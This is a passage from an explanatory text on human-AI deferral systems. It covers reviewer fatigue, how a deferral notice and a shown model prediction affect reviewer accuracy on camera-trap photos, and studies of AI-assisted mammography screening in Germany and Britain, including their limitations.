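The algorithm was tested on mathematical and medical questions. On the medical ones, taking the expert's queue into account made no difference when the expert could finish each case before the next arrived, but it greatly reduced the cost when the expert was slower. The model assumes that experts are always right, however long the queue.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop the assumption that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. In their simulations, a reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as the workload grows. On one of their curves, for a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches almost 100% after ten reviews, and falls to 85% after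 75. If the model has an 88% chance of classifying a case correctly, the system should defer the case to the reviewer at the start of the session but let the model decide after 75 reviews.

Each deferral also tires the reviewer, making them less accurate on later cases, so it may be better to save the reviewer for harder ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a deferral rule to take this into account, and at the same coverage it was more accurate than rules that treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. The reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the kind of curve the method assumes. Real reviewers take breaks and may tire faster on difficult cases, so the size of the gain in practice is uncertain.

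### What to tell the reviewer

Most research on deferral assumes that people answer a deferred case just as they would have without a model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using camera-trap photographs from the Serengeti. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs that a model had deferred. Participants had to say whether each photograph contained an animal, which might be far away or well camouflaged.

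Every participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions, with or without the model's prediction and with or without a notice that the model had deferred. The model had deferred all 80 photographs, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. They chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on exactly half. The table shows the participants' accuracy. The two approximate figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

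| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they didn't measure effort or time.

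Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. The researchers attribute the difference to people already tending to agree with the model's correct predictions, so that seeing those predictions changed fewer minds. Without seeing the predictions, participants gave answers that matched 70% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones.

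Whether showing the prediction helps or hurts overall therefore depends on how often the model is right about the cases it defers. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would raise accuracy overall if the model was right on more than 63% of deferred photographs. In the full test set, it was right on 58% of them, so showing predictions would probably have lowered accuracy by less than one point instead of about two. Showing the prediction might help in a system like the river system above, which defers many cases its model would have got right.

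These results come mostly from people without special training. Two experts who work with Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed somewhat. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. Bernhardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which incorrect predictions misled even expert readers of medical images.

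The experiment also shows how hard the deferred cases can be for people. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti photographs were individually right about 96% of the time on a balanced set of images, but the online participants were right on only 58% of the deferred photographs. This is partly because they were different people and because the experiment deliberately included photographs that the model got wrong. But when participants couldn't see the model's predictions, they were right on 51% of the photographs it misclassified, compared with 66% of the rest.

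The system deferred about 1% of photographs. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would need at most about 3 hours a month to check these, compared with about 300 hours to check every photograph. Telling reviewers that the system had deferred a photograph raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, but because they review so few photographs, this would raise the accuracy of the whole system by only about 0.04 points. The effect would be much larger in a system that defers 30% of its cases.

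### Breast cancer screening

Mammography, the X-ray exam used to screen for breast cancer, suits deferral well because radiologists may read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each exam independently, and a consensus conference may settle the doubtful ones.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested a reject option on past examinations from the German screening programme. The algorithm classified the examinations on which its confidence was high and referred the rest to a radiologist. Several of the researchers worked at Vara, which developed the algorithm.

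The algorithm alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but combining it with radiologists improved on their results. On data from two screening sites not involved in its development, the combination raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6 percentage points and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 1.0 point. At this setting, the algorithm correctly identified 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist. A model that is worse than its reviewers overall can therefore still improve the system if it is better than they are on the cases it decides without them.

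The study was retrospective, so for referred cases the researchers used the decisions that radiologists had made at the time. Those radiologists had read the doubtful examinations mixed in with many easy ones, and without a message from an algorithm. In a real system, radiologists would see mainly doubtful examinations and would know that an algorithm had referred them. The experiment with camera-trap photographs suggests that this could make them more careful, but a long run of difficult cases could also tire them.

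The German PRAIM study, published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed a system of this kind in everyday use. It covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists reading the examination used the AI.

The AI system labelled examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also provided a safety net for examinations that the radiologist judged unsuspicious but the system rated highly suspicious. In these cases, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

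Radiologists still read the cases, including those labelled "normal", whereas under a strict reject option the classifier's confident answers are final. The results therefore don't show what would happen if nobody looked at the examinations labelled "normal".

| | With AI support | Without AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
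| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

With AI support, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, a statistically significant increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They did not recall more women, and the difference in recall rates was small enough to be due to chance.

But PRAIM didn't assign examinations to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI system, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. If they tended to use it for examinations that looked easy, the two groups would contain different mixes of cases. The researchers adjusted for the system's assessment of each examination and for which radiologists read it, but they couldn't adjust for everything that might have affected the choice, such as how much time a radiologist had that day or a suspicion based on something the system hadn't detected.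 A randomized trial would balance such differences on average.

Detection rates also don't fully measure the benefit to patients. Finding more cancers is useful if earlier treatment prevents harm, but some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms. Researchers have to follow the women for years and count the cancers diagnosed between screenings to find out how many were missed in each group.

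A British study from March 2026 includes such a follow-up, lasting 39 months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five National Health Service screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each examination. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the radiologist, or about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The system also detected a quarter of the cancers that doctors had diagnosed only between screenings.

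The researchers then simulated replacing the second radiologist with the AI system. Reading time fell by 32%, and the number of cancers detected rose by 17.7%. A radiologist still reads every examination in this arrangement, so the AI system saves work without deciding any case alone. The increase in detection is almost the same as in PRAIM, but it was simulated.

The British researchers also ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence the women's care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold.
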